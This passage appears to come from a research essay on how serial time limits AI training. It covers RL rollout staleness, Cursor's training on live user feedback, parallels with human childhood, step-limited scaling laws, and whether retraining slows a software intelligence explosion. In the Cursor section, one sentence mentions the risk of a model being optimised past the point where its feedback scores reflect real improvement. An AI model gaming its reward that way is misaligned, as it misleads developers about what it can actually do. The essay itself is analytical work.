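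*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives more reason for optimism, because it found that even extremely old rollouts still contained useful information. With ordinary clipping, training on these rollouts levelled off at a lower accuracy, and with looser clipping it improved early but later collapsed. The damage came from a narrow class of updates, which push down tokens from failed attempts when those tokens already have low probability under the current model. If methods that suppress these updates also work for large models and long tasks, developers could accept much more staleness than they do now.

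Long tasks also produce more outdated rollouts, because more model updates happen before each rollout ends. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that a system that discards the most outdated rollouts may therefore reject harder problems more often. A strict limit on staleness could leave the model with too little practice on the tasks that take longest.

### Feedback from people and the physical world

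Faster chips shorten the part of a rollout in which the model generates text. Suppose an eight-hour rollout consists of six hours of text generation and two hours of waiting for a person to reply or a chemical reaction to finish. Chips that generate tokens ten times as fast reduce the rollout to 2.6 hours, and 1,000 synchronous updates then take 108 days instead of 333. Even faster chips could not bring the rollout below two hours, because they would not shorten the wait.

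Developers avoid most such waits by training in simulated environments. This works well for programming, since a copy of a computer behaves like the original. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor, observe that robotics is much harder to simulate faithfully, and that a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it. They train Cursor's programming model, Composer, partly on the reactions of real users.

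Each cycle of this training takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into scores, updates the model, checks it for regressions and releases it. At that pace, 1,000 successive cycles would take about 208 days. More users would supply more data in each cycle, which helps because the scores are noisy, but they would not respond sooner.

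Jackson and colleagues keep the training data as close as possible to the current version of the model, because they expect outdated data to make training harder and to increase the risk of optimising the scores past the point where they reflect real improvement. Most users currently respond within an hour. The developers expect feedback to become less frequent as the model takes on longer background tasks, perhaps arriving only every few hours, though each response will then judge a complete piece of work.

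Laboratory work could involve much longer delays. If an experiment takes a week and every update waits for its result, a developer can update the model only 52 times a year. If the experiment requires growing a crop for a season, the limit is one or two updates a year. A developer with enough money can help the model learn more from each round by running thousands of experiments in the same week, training on old results, and using a simulation wherever one is accurate enough. But an experiment whose design depends on an earlier result can't start until that result arrives.

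## Where does the comparison with childhood hold and where does it fail?

Children also have to wait for the world to respond before they can build on the result. This likeness to a training run is easy to notice, but few people have developed it. Most of them compare amounts of computation, or what infants learn, and mention elapsed time only in passing.

### Brains as trained models

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most direct comparison in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He argued that much of what sets humans apart from other primates comes from a bigger brain and a longer childhood, which he likened to a bigger model and more training time. Other animals can't sustain this because too many would die before they could use what they had learned. He gave the example of a small animal with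 a 50 per cent chance of dying every few months. If the interval is three months, half of the young live to three months but only one in 1,024 lives to thirty months. He said the losses from a longer childhood therefore rise exponentially, while the cost of adding GPUs to a training run rises almost in proportion to their number.

The exponential penalty is much milder for humans. At the forager death rate of about 2.6 per cent a year, ten more years of childhood would reduce the number of people who survive to adulthood by 23 per cent. Shulman's contrast also compares an animal, which can learn more only by taking more time, with a developer, which can buy more chips. A developer that has to take more time instead also faces an exponential penalty, because rivals' hardware and methods keep improving.

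Shulman also told Patel that animals are badly undertrained, and that compute-optimal training would give a human-sized brain "many millions of years of education". That estimate holds if each synapse counts as one parameter and each parameter needs 20 tokens, a ratio measured on language models. A brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would then need 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens, and someone who read three tokens a second without sleeping would need roughly 20 to 200 million years to read them. But Shulman accepts that brains learn more efficiently than current models, so it is doubtful that the ratio applies to brains.

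In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, which she pictured as AI able to speed up economic growth about tenfold. One of her reference points, the *lifetime anchor*, is the computation a brain performs between birth and peak productivity. This is 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years).

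Cotra was sceptical of this anchor and raised the estimate about a thousandfold, partly because each of three AI systems she examined had needed at least a hundred human lifetimes of experience. She also pointed out that 10²⁴ FLOP was only about ten times the largest run of 2019, so if that were enough, some company would probably have done it already. Grok 4 was later trained with an estimated 500 times the lifetime figure, and growth has not accelerated tenfold, so the unadjusted anchor was too low for the methods developers have used. Whatever its value, the anchor is a number of operations and doesn't set a minimum length for a run.

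### One childhood and one training run

The table compares a forager's childhood with the pre-training of Arcee's Trinity Large. As in the foraging data, childhood runs from birth to the birth of a first child. Its computation is based on Cotra's figure for the brain, and its number of updates is calculated as one for every quarter of a second awake, a typical human reaction time. The values for Trinity Large come from or are calculated from its technical report and Arcee's statements.

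| | Human childhood | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | about 20 years | 33 days |
| Computation | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Serial updates | no agreed unit; 1.7 billion on the assumption above | about 138,800 gradient steps |
| Experience | about 420 million waking seconds | 17 trillion tokens, or 180,000 years of non-stop reading |
| Experience processed in parallel | one person's | 12,288 to 16,384 passages per step |
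| What remains afterwards | skills in one brain, which others must learn for themselves | weights that a computer can copy exactly |

A second of experience and a gradient step are different units. Each of Trinity's steps used more than 100 million tokens, which would take a person over a year to read without a break. Nobody knows how many synapses a second of experience changes, and some of the change happens later, during sleep. A second also contains sights, sounds and movements that a word count leaves out. The figure of 1.7 billion therefore counts only the opportunities a child might have to learn from one moment before the next.

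The computation row is more informative, although estimates of the brain's computation could be wrong by orders of magnitude. On Cotra's central estimate, the run did about twice as much computation as a childhood in less than a two-hundredth of the time, because it learned from thousands of passages at once. Christopher Kanan of the University of Rochester says that a person would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read all the text used to train a large language model. That is about right for Trinity's 17 trillion tokens if the person reads two hours a day for 70 years.

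### Pre-training or a single rollout?

The table treats childhood as the counterpart of pre-training, as some developmental scientists do for infancy. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) starts from the observation that human newborns' brains are not especially immature compared with those of species that are helpless for a shorter time, so immaturity can't be the whole reason for their helplessness. In Trinity College Dublin's *Babies use 'helpless' infant period to learn powerful foundation models*, Rhodri Cusack explains that he and his co-authors propose that infants use this period as developers use pre-training, to find general patterns before they have to perform any particular task, which makes later learning faster.

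Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, find the evidence about newborn brains compelling but object to this picture of infants. The disagreement matters for serial time. A recording of what a passive infant saw and heard could, in principle, be split into pieces, and a model could train on thousands of them at once, in any order. But if infants choose what to look at and reach for according to what they already know, each experience depends on earlier learning, much as in reinforcement learning, where the next rollout should come from an updated model.

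Cotra also considers a comparison in which evolution is the training run and a whole lifetime is one long rollout, of which childhood is one part. She expected transformative AI to need training in how to learn, because models trained in the ordinary way learn much less from each example than people do. Natural selection improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations.

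To tell which of two similar models learns better, a developer might have to watch both learn for months or years. Cotra calls the amount of experience needed for each such comparison the *effective horizon length*. If each attempt at learning covers three years of experience and training takes 1,000 successive updates, the run would last 3,000 years at human speed. Cotra suggests that a model might go through a few years of experience in a few hours. At three hours per attempt, 1,000 updates would take 125 days. The environment would have to run just as fast, so interaction with people could supply only a tiny share of the data.

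Early feedback can shorten the horizon. Cotra gives the example of adults who approve when children do homework or brush their teeth, years before the benefits arrive. A model could likewise learn from people's judgements of its early decisions, provided those people can tell which decisions will work out well.

Cotra's median estimate of the computation needed is about 10²⁷ FLOP for the adjusted lifetime anchor and 10⁴¹ for one based on all of evolution. According to the essay *Bio Anchors*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky places the right reference point somewhere between the two. Evolution finds improvements by chance, while a child's brain is already good at extracting information from what it observes. Gradient descent fits neither description well, because it calculates the direction of each change but starts with little of what a newborn brain inherits.

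### Early death and obsolescence

None of these writers makes the closest mathematical comparison, which comes from putting Charnov's model of maturity next to the model of training length that Sevilla and colleagues developed. An animal that matures later risks dying first, and a developer that trains for longer has to start with older chips and methods. If the effective computing power a dollar buys grows at rate g, a run that starts L years before its deadline uses technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL). The two quantities to maximise are then

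animal: e^(−μt) · P(t)

training run: e^(−gL) · L

where μ is the death rate, t the age at maturity and P(t) the adult's reproductive output. If P(t) is proportional to t, the expressions are identical apart from their symbols. The best age at maturity is then 1/μ, just as the best length of a run is 1/g.

Developers' runs are short for much the same reason as a mouse's childhood, which is that the rate that sets the best length is high. With the 2025 estimate of 1.40 a year for g, the best run lasts 8.6 months. If 1.40 were a death rate, three quarters of the animals in a population would die every year. Shulman's small animal, if it has an even chance of dying every three months, would do best to mature at 4.3 months. With the much lower death rate of foragers, the best age at maturity would be 39 years.

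The comparison fails when learning has diminishing returns. If adult output grows only as the square root of the time spent learning, an animal should mature at half of 1/μ, or 19.5 years for the forager, because death removes the adult's whole output regardless of how much the last year of learning added. (The square root is only an illustration, and the closeness of this result to the real figure isn't evidence for it.) Under the same assumption, the best length of a training run doesn't change. Obsolescence reduces the effective compute that goes into the model, so capability would be proportional to the square root of L · e^(−gL), which peaks at the same L as before.

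Obsolescence is also gradual and fairly predictable. A developer that trains for far too long loses effective compute but still has a usable model, whereas an animal that dies a week before maturity leaves no offspring. Natural selection can favour a risky delay if it pays off on average across many animals, but a company with one large run cannot spread the risk over many runs.

The two rates also have different causes. Rivals and chip makers determine much of g, so if the whole industry slowed down, longer runs would become worthwhile for everyone. But an animal's risk from predators does not generally fall when its neighbours take longer to grow up.

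### Merging, copying and resuming

A developer can combine what thousands of copies of a model learn from different text, which nobody can do with ten children who have spent a year reading different books. Combining copies works well up to the critical batch size, and DiLoCo's workers can even learn separately for 30 steps before merging, with little harm. But 30 steps are a tiny part of a run, so that result doesn't show that copies could train separately for months and then combine everything they had learned.

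Children learn from a single stream of experience, but this doesn't show that intelligence can only develop that way. Animals can't split into copies and merge again, so natural selection could not have favoured a way of learning that used this. The length of childhood therefore doesn't show whether brains learn in a way that would allow merging. If they don't, a future AI system that learned more like a brain might be harder to train in parallel than current models.

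Developers can also run as many copies of a finished model as available computers allow, while every new person has to go through childhood. Copying makes training far more valuable, but it does not shorten the first run or change the best training length, because running n copies multiplies the benefit of every possible length by n. The prospect of many copies is a reason to spend more on chips, and on getting them sooner, rather than to train for more years.

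Copying removes the condition behind the gray ceiling, because one successful training run can supply any number of working models, even if the run takes longer than a childhood.

The comparison between death and obsolescence is weaker because a developer can save a run's weights and optimizer state, then continue on different hardware. Sevilla and colleagues note that this doesn't help a developer with a fixed budget, who should spend all of it on the date when it buys the most computation before the deadline. But if better methods can start from the old weights, an unfinished run stays competitive when those methods appear.

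Unlike a child, who can't move a half-finished education into a better brain, a developer can save a model's weights and resume training on better hardware. But saving the weights only preserves progress. If a run needs 100,000 successive steps, a developer who divides it into five stages still has to complete all of them.

### Growing a body and inheriting a head start

Children spend part of those 20 years growing, whereas a language model usually has all its parameters from the first training step. Learning alone would therefore take less time than childhood does, though the fieldwork on hunting can't show how much less.

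Inheritance biases the comparison in the other direction. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, the structure of language and how physical objects behave. A model trained from random weights has to learn these things from data unless its developers find a way to build them in. If the inherited part is large, 20 years greatly understates the learning behind an adult mind, because much of that learning happened during evolution. There is no reliable estimate of the size of either correction, so the length of childhood is a poor guide to the minimum training time for a model of similar ability.

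### Culture as pooled learning

Humans can learn in parallel. Thousands of people can try different ways to fish, and everyone else can copy the best one. Shulman argued that this made large brains worthwhile. Other primates pick up techniques by watching one another, but they don't teach them, so a useful discovery is easily lost. He told Patel that technology had advanced faster in larger connected populations, and that the small, isolated population of Tasmania lost some of its fishing techniques.

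Culture therefore makes the human species a closer match to a training run than a single child is. Language models also depend on culture, since most of their training text records what people have already discovered. But although culture lets people share what they have learned, each person still has to learn it. A mathematician can publish a proof that took ten years to find, and a student may understand it in a week, but only after the years of school mathematics that every new reader needs.

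Copies of a model can receive data much faster than people can. A person who read three tokens a second for every waking hour of a 20-year childhood would take in about 1.3 billion tokens. When many copies of a 6-billion-parameter model combine their gradients, each receives about 12 billion numbers at every step. Tokens and gradient values aren't equivalent, and a sentence can convey an idea that took centuries to develop. Still, the copies end each step with identical parameters, whereas two people who have read the same book usually remember different parts of it.

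Teaching can save serial time by putting lessons in a good order. Shulman observed that schools arrange material and test the skills they want pupils to acquire, rather than having them open library books at random pages. In 2023 he thought developers had little reason to do the same while they could still collect more text from the internet. He expected more capable models to generate exercises suited to their own level, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned by playing opponents of its own strength. Such exercises could reduce the number of steps a model needs, but if each exercise is based on the model's latest mistakes, it can't be written until the model has made them.

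## Does time to learn limit how large a model can usefully be?

Learning time limits model size if, for a developer with three months and any number of chips, there is a number of parameters beyond which a larger model is no better at the end of the three months. The number of chips has to be left open because a fixed number creates a best size for a different reason. On the same chips, a larger model gets through less text in the time available, and beyond some size the missing text hurts performance more than the extra parameters help. In their 2020 scaling study, Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. The limit set by a fixed number of chips would exist even if every training step could be made instantaneous with enough chips.

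A model could be too large for the available time in three senses:

- The developer cannot train it at all.
- The developer can train it, but not compute-optimally, because it can't get through about 20 tokens per parameter.
- It ends up better than a smaller model, but the gain is too small to pay for.

Serial time limits make almost no model literally impossible to train. At 9 microseconds per multiplication, three months is enough for one gradient step through a network of about 200 billion blocks. Step latency sets a ceiling of 440 trillion parameters only for compute-optimal training. A model twice that size would get half as much text per parameter, which is a poor use of compute, but it could still be better than the smaller one, depending on how loss changes with size when the number of steps is fixed.

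### Larger models learn more per step

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss of their language models with a formula that counts steps:

L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S_min)^0.76

N is the number of parameters, and S_min is the number of steps the run would have taken with a very large batch. The constants are N_c = 6.5 × 10¹³ and S_c = 2,100. Fixing the number of steps fixes the second term, but each doubling of the model still lowers the first term by about 5 per cent, so the formula sets no maximum size.

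The formula also implies that a larger model needs fewer steps to reach a given loss. Its first term is smaller, so training can stop while the second term is still fairly high. The table compares models of various sizes with the one that reaches a given loss using the least compute. The figures for a model 2.2 times larger are the researchers' own, and the rest follow from their formula.

| Model size | Steps to the same loss | Training compute |
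|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times larger | 45% fewer | 20% more |
| 10 times larger | 72% fewer | 2.8 times as much |
| 100 times larger | 84% fewer | 16 times as much |
| unlimited | 96% fewer | unlimited |

Kaplan and colleagues warn against trusting the equation for very large models, because their training would stop so early that the fitted curve no longer describes it. Within its range, however, the equation implies that a developer short of time but not of chips should train a larger model than the compute-optimal one. This reverses the biological argument, in which a larger brain takes longer to become useful.

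"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" criticised the common practice of training a model until it has almost stopped improving. A larger model stopped at about 10 per cent above its final loss, the loss it would reach if training continued, can match a smaller model trained to within 2 per cent of its own. The larger model has 2.7 times as many parameters but needs 7.7 times fewer updates and 65 per cent less compute.

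Kaplan and colleagues did suggest one limit on useful size, but it came from the information in text, not time. Their trends for compute and data contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and they conjectured that language models reach their best performance near that point. The contradiction arose because they expected training text to grow only as the 0.26 power of compute. Under the later rule of 20 tokens per parameter, text grows as the 0.5 power of compute, and by their own exponents the loss limited by data then falls almost as fast as the loss limited by compute. Grok 4 used about 600 times the compute of the conjectured end point, which they considered uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

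### A million steps

The three-term law that Schaipp fitted to more recent runs separates steps from batch size:

L = E₀ + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

When the number of steps K is fixed, the C/K^γ term in the loss stays the same however large the model or the batch becomes. This limits how low the loss can go but doesn't set a maximum model size. A larger model always lowers the loss a little more, though never all the way to that limit.

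For example, a run of a million steps with a batch of 4 million tokens lasts three months if each step takes about eight seconds. The table gives the final loss, calculated with the constants for each of Schaipp's two collections of runs.

| Parameters | Loss, Li and colleagues' constants | Loss, OpenEuroLLM constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.755 | 1.901 |
| 10 billion | 1.541 | 1.694 |
| 100 billion | 1.383 | 1.588 |
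| 1 trillion | 1.266 | 1.534 |
| 10 trillion | 1.180 | 1.506 |
| unlimited | 0.938 | 1.477 |

Each row uses ten times the compute of the row above. Going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters lowers the loss by 0.09 with one set of constants and by 0.03 with the other. Using the same compute to enlarge the batch tenfold instead lowers it by 0.16 or 0.13. A developer with a fixed number of steps should therefore keep increasing both model size and batch size as the budget grows. The best balance between them is where αA/N^α equals βB/M^β. With a hundred times the compute, the best model is 11 times larger by Li and colleagues' constants but only 2.4 times larger by OpenEuroLLM's.

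Above about 70 billion parameters by one set of constants, or 20 billion by the other, doubling the number of steps in this example lowers the loss more than doubling the model's size, and both changes use the same compute. But extra steps also lower the loss slowly. The step term is about 0.35 or 0.32 after a million steps, and halving it would take 45 or 85 times as many. At the same pace, the three-month run would have to last 11 or 21 years.

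These numbers are rough, partly because models above about a billion parameters lie outside the range of Schaipp's data, though a million steps and a batch of 4 million tokens lie within it. The estimate of zero remaining loss for Li and colleagues' runs is another reason for caution. When Schaipp fitted the same runs with the older formula, which has one term for size and one for data, the remaining loss was 1.26. In that fit, having only 4 trillion tokens adds about 0.28 to the loss, compared with roughly 0.93 for the batch and step terms together in the three-term law. Much of the loss in those two terms may be loss that no training could remove.

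The 2020 formula gives a penalty of 0.009 for a million steps, nearly 40 times smaller than the three-term law gives. One likely reason is that Kaplan and colleagues included losses from partway through runs mostly scheduled to last 250,000 steps, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so their curves probably exaggerate how fast extra steps help. Schaipp used only the final loss of each run.

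The two laws give different estimates of how much a time limit hurts performance, but both imply that a larger model is better after the same number of steps. They agree on this partly because of their form. Each law is a sum of terms that either fall with model size or do not depend on it, so neither could show a maximum useful size, even if one existed outside the range of the experiments.

### Where a maximum could come from

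There are two ways in which time could bear harder on large models. They need more text, and they usually have more layers.

Under the three-term law, a million steps at the loss-minimising batch size cover about 26 trillion tokens with Li and colleagues' constants and about 130 trillion with OpenEuroLLM's. Those amounts are compute-optimal for models with 1.3 trillion and 6.7 trillion parameters. To train a larger model in a million steps, a developer has to use a batch larger than the loss-minimising size or fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. Either choice wastes some compute, and the waste increases gradually with model size.

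Additional layers have a different effect, because they make every step take longer. A developer with a fixed number of months then gets fewer steps from a larger model, even with unlimited chips. If depth grows as the 0.27 power of the number of parameters, as it did in the models behind the 2022 estimate of compute-optimal training, the number of steps that fit into the time falls by the same power. The loss is then lowest where

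α · A/N^α = 0.27 · γ · C/K^γ

The left side is the proportional benefit of more parameters, and the right side is the harm from the steps they displace. Beyond this point, a larger model is worse. For a three-month run at the minimum latency, starting from 100 blocks at 50 billion parameters, the best size is about 50 trillion parameters with OpenEuroLLM's constants and about 180 quadrillion with Li and colleagues'.

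The two estimates differ almost 4,000-fold, so they can't be used for planning, but they show that a maximum useful size can exist when larger models are also deeper. Exceeding that size would raise the loss only slightly at first. With either set of constants, the loss is only about 0.004 higher for a model ten times larger than the best size. That model would use about five times the compute rather than ten, because it takes fewer steps in the same time, but the extra compute would bring no benefit. Expense would therefore limit model size well before the higher loss did.

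The maximum size disappears if the developer makes the model wider instead of deeper. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape made little difference to its loss at a fixed number of parameters. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. By their formula, a loss 3 per cent higher is equivalent to about a third fewer parameters, while a step through 6 layers has an eighth of the latency of a step through 48. They noted that wide layers are also easier to split between machines. But these models had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers still expected depth and width to grow together in larger models.

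Larger batches would also relax the limit, and so would methods that learn more from each example. If a new method needed only a tenth of the text, the best batch size would shrink too, so the relation between text and batch size in Li and colleagues' runs implies that training would take 2.7 times fewer steps rather than ten times fewer. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects that AI systems will eventually find learning methods that need no more examples than people do. Nobody has developed such a method, and its best batch size might not follow the relation in Li and colleagues' runs.

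A developer would run short of chips, power and data before reaching the latency wall. A three-month run at the wall, about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, would need between two and three billion H100s running at full speed. Those chips alone would draw nearly two terawatts, around half of the world's average electricity output. The run would also need quadrillions of tokens. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028.

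### If each successor needs a training run

Training time may affect the speed of AI progress more than it affects the size of models. AI systems already do a growing share of the research used to build their successors. Better systems would do better research, which would produce still better systems. Chan and colleagues use *intelligence explosion* for an acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years happen within months or less. They focus on software because better algorithms can be used immediately, while new chips need factories.

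Whether this loop speeds up depends on r, the *returns to research effort*. If r is above 1, progress accelerates because each round of improvement adds more research capacity than is needed to keep finding ideas as they get harder; otherwise, progress doesn't accelerate, and it fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, with wide uncertainty. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times its present rate within about a year and a half.

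If AI progress became ten times faster, a three-month training run would span two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and most discoveries made during the run couldn't improve the model until the next one. Chan and colleagues list long training runs among the main frictions that could prevent an intelligence explosion, but they found no direct evidence of how much the runs would slow it down.

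Tom Davidson tried to estimate the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presented as a rough research note. Without retraining, he estimated, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the developer also has to halve the length of its training runs, or they would take up a growing share of each cycle. It can do so by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace of progress then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The proportional delay is much larger if progress would otherwise have been explosive. For example, if one software doubling would have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises the number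 to two.

This argument assumes that a run with half the compute takes half the time. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't divide the work finely enough among their chips. The assumption is reasonable for current runs because their steps take far longer than the latency minimum. The time for a run of Grok 4's size could be halved more than seven times, from three months to ten hours, before it reached the idealised minimum. If the true minimum is ten times longer, the time could still be halved four times.

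Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. It starts with an AI model trained on 10²⁹ FLOP, and software initially improves about ten times as fast as today. The table gives the time until capabilities in the spreadsheet become infinite, though in reality they would reach some other limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 100 days | Retraining, first run 30 days |
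|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take roughly three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days and twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs become shorter before it starts or developers can improve their models substantially without retraining.

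Only part of this slowdown comes from waiting. The version with retraining splits compute equally between training and research, while the other version puts all of it into research. If research speed is proportional to compute, that difference alone doubles the duration, which accounts for most of the effect in the last column. In the model, retraining is also continuous, so improvements reach the AI systems gradually. Ege Erdil, co-author of the study of latency limits, built a version in which each new AI model has to be trained from scratch. The growth in effective training compute after 200 days is 100-fold in the text describing the results, but 13-fold in the accompanying figures.

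Developers would have good reason to shorten their training runs as progress sped up. In Sevilla and colleagues' model of training length, the best length would fall from 8.6 months to about 32 days if algorithms improved ten times as fast and hardware progress did not speed up. A gradual acceleration would therefore come closer to Davidson's 30-day case, or to the 20 per cent estimate, than to the 100-day case.

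### A floor on the length of a generation

Economic models of an intelligence explosion often use the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the capability of the AI systems. When r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. In this equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation leaves out the *generation time*, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is.

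Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if there is no minimum length for a generation. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into six months. If no generation can be shorter than ten hours, the halving stops after seven or eight rounds, and from then on there are at most about 73 generations a month. A minimum training time would have this effect if every generation had to include a training run.

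Most frictions lengthen each step in proportion rather than setting a minimum length. Forethought's essay on data argues that a shortage of expert-quality data could make every step take 50 per cent longer, but each step would still be shorter than the one before. The halving series would then add up to nine months instead of six. This argument does not apply to a minimum measured in hours, which stays the same however capable the systems become.

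Whether the floor prevents an "intelligence explosion" depends on the definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which a fixed generation time rules out. Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress fit into months, which 73 generations a month could easily allow. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if dA/dt is proportional to A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

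*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay explicitly, as the interval between an improvement in capability and its return as higher research productivity. The simplest equation with such a delay shows how it slows growth. Suppose that research speed depends on the capability that existed τ months ago:

dA/dt = a · A(t − τ)

With a delay τ, capability grows at a steady rate λ that satisfies λ = a · e^(−λτ), where a is the growth rate without a delay. Capability that would double every month without a delay doubles every 1.6 months with a one-month delay and every 2.4 months with a three-month delay. The delay lowers the growth rate but never brings it to zero.

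A shortage of compute might make progress fade instead of accelerate, which a delay can't do. Forethought notes that some algorithmic advances only help when models are trained with more compute and data. If holding training compute constant would halve the speed of progress, it would also halve r. The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite would then fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, low enough for progress to fade.

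Developers can also improve a model without repeating its pre-training. Chan and colleagues mention further training of the same model, and more efficient methods that reach a given capability with less training, but say it is unclear how far either can go. Davidson adds software that lets a finished model run on less compute, so a developer can run more AI researchers on the same chips as soon as the software works. The reinforcement learning run that raised Qwen 3.8's score on building software repositories took just over three days. If such improvements accumulate, the generation time could be days even while pre-training takes months. But as the systems take on longer research projects, each update may have to wait for longer rollouts, and a project that includes a large training experiment can't finish before the experiment does.
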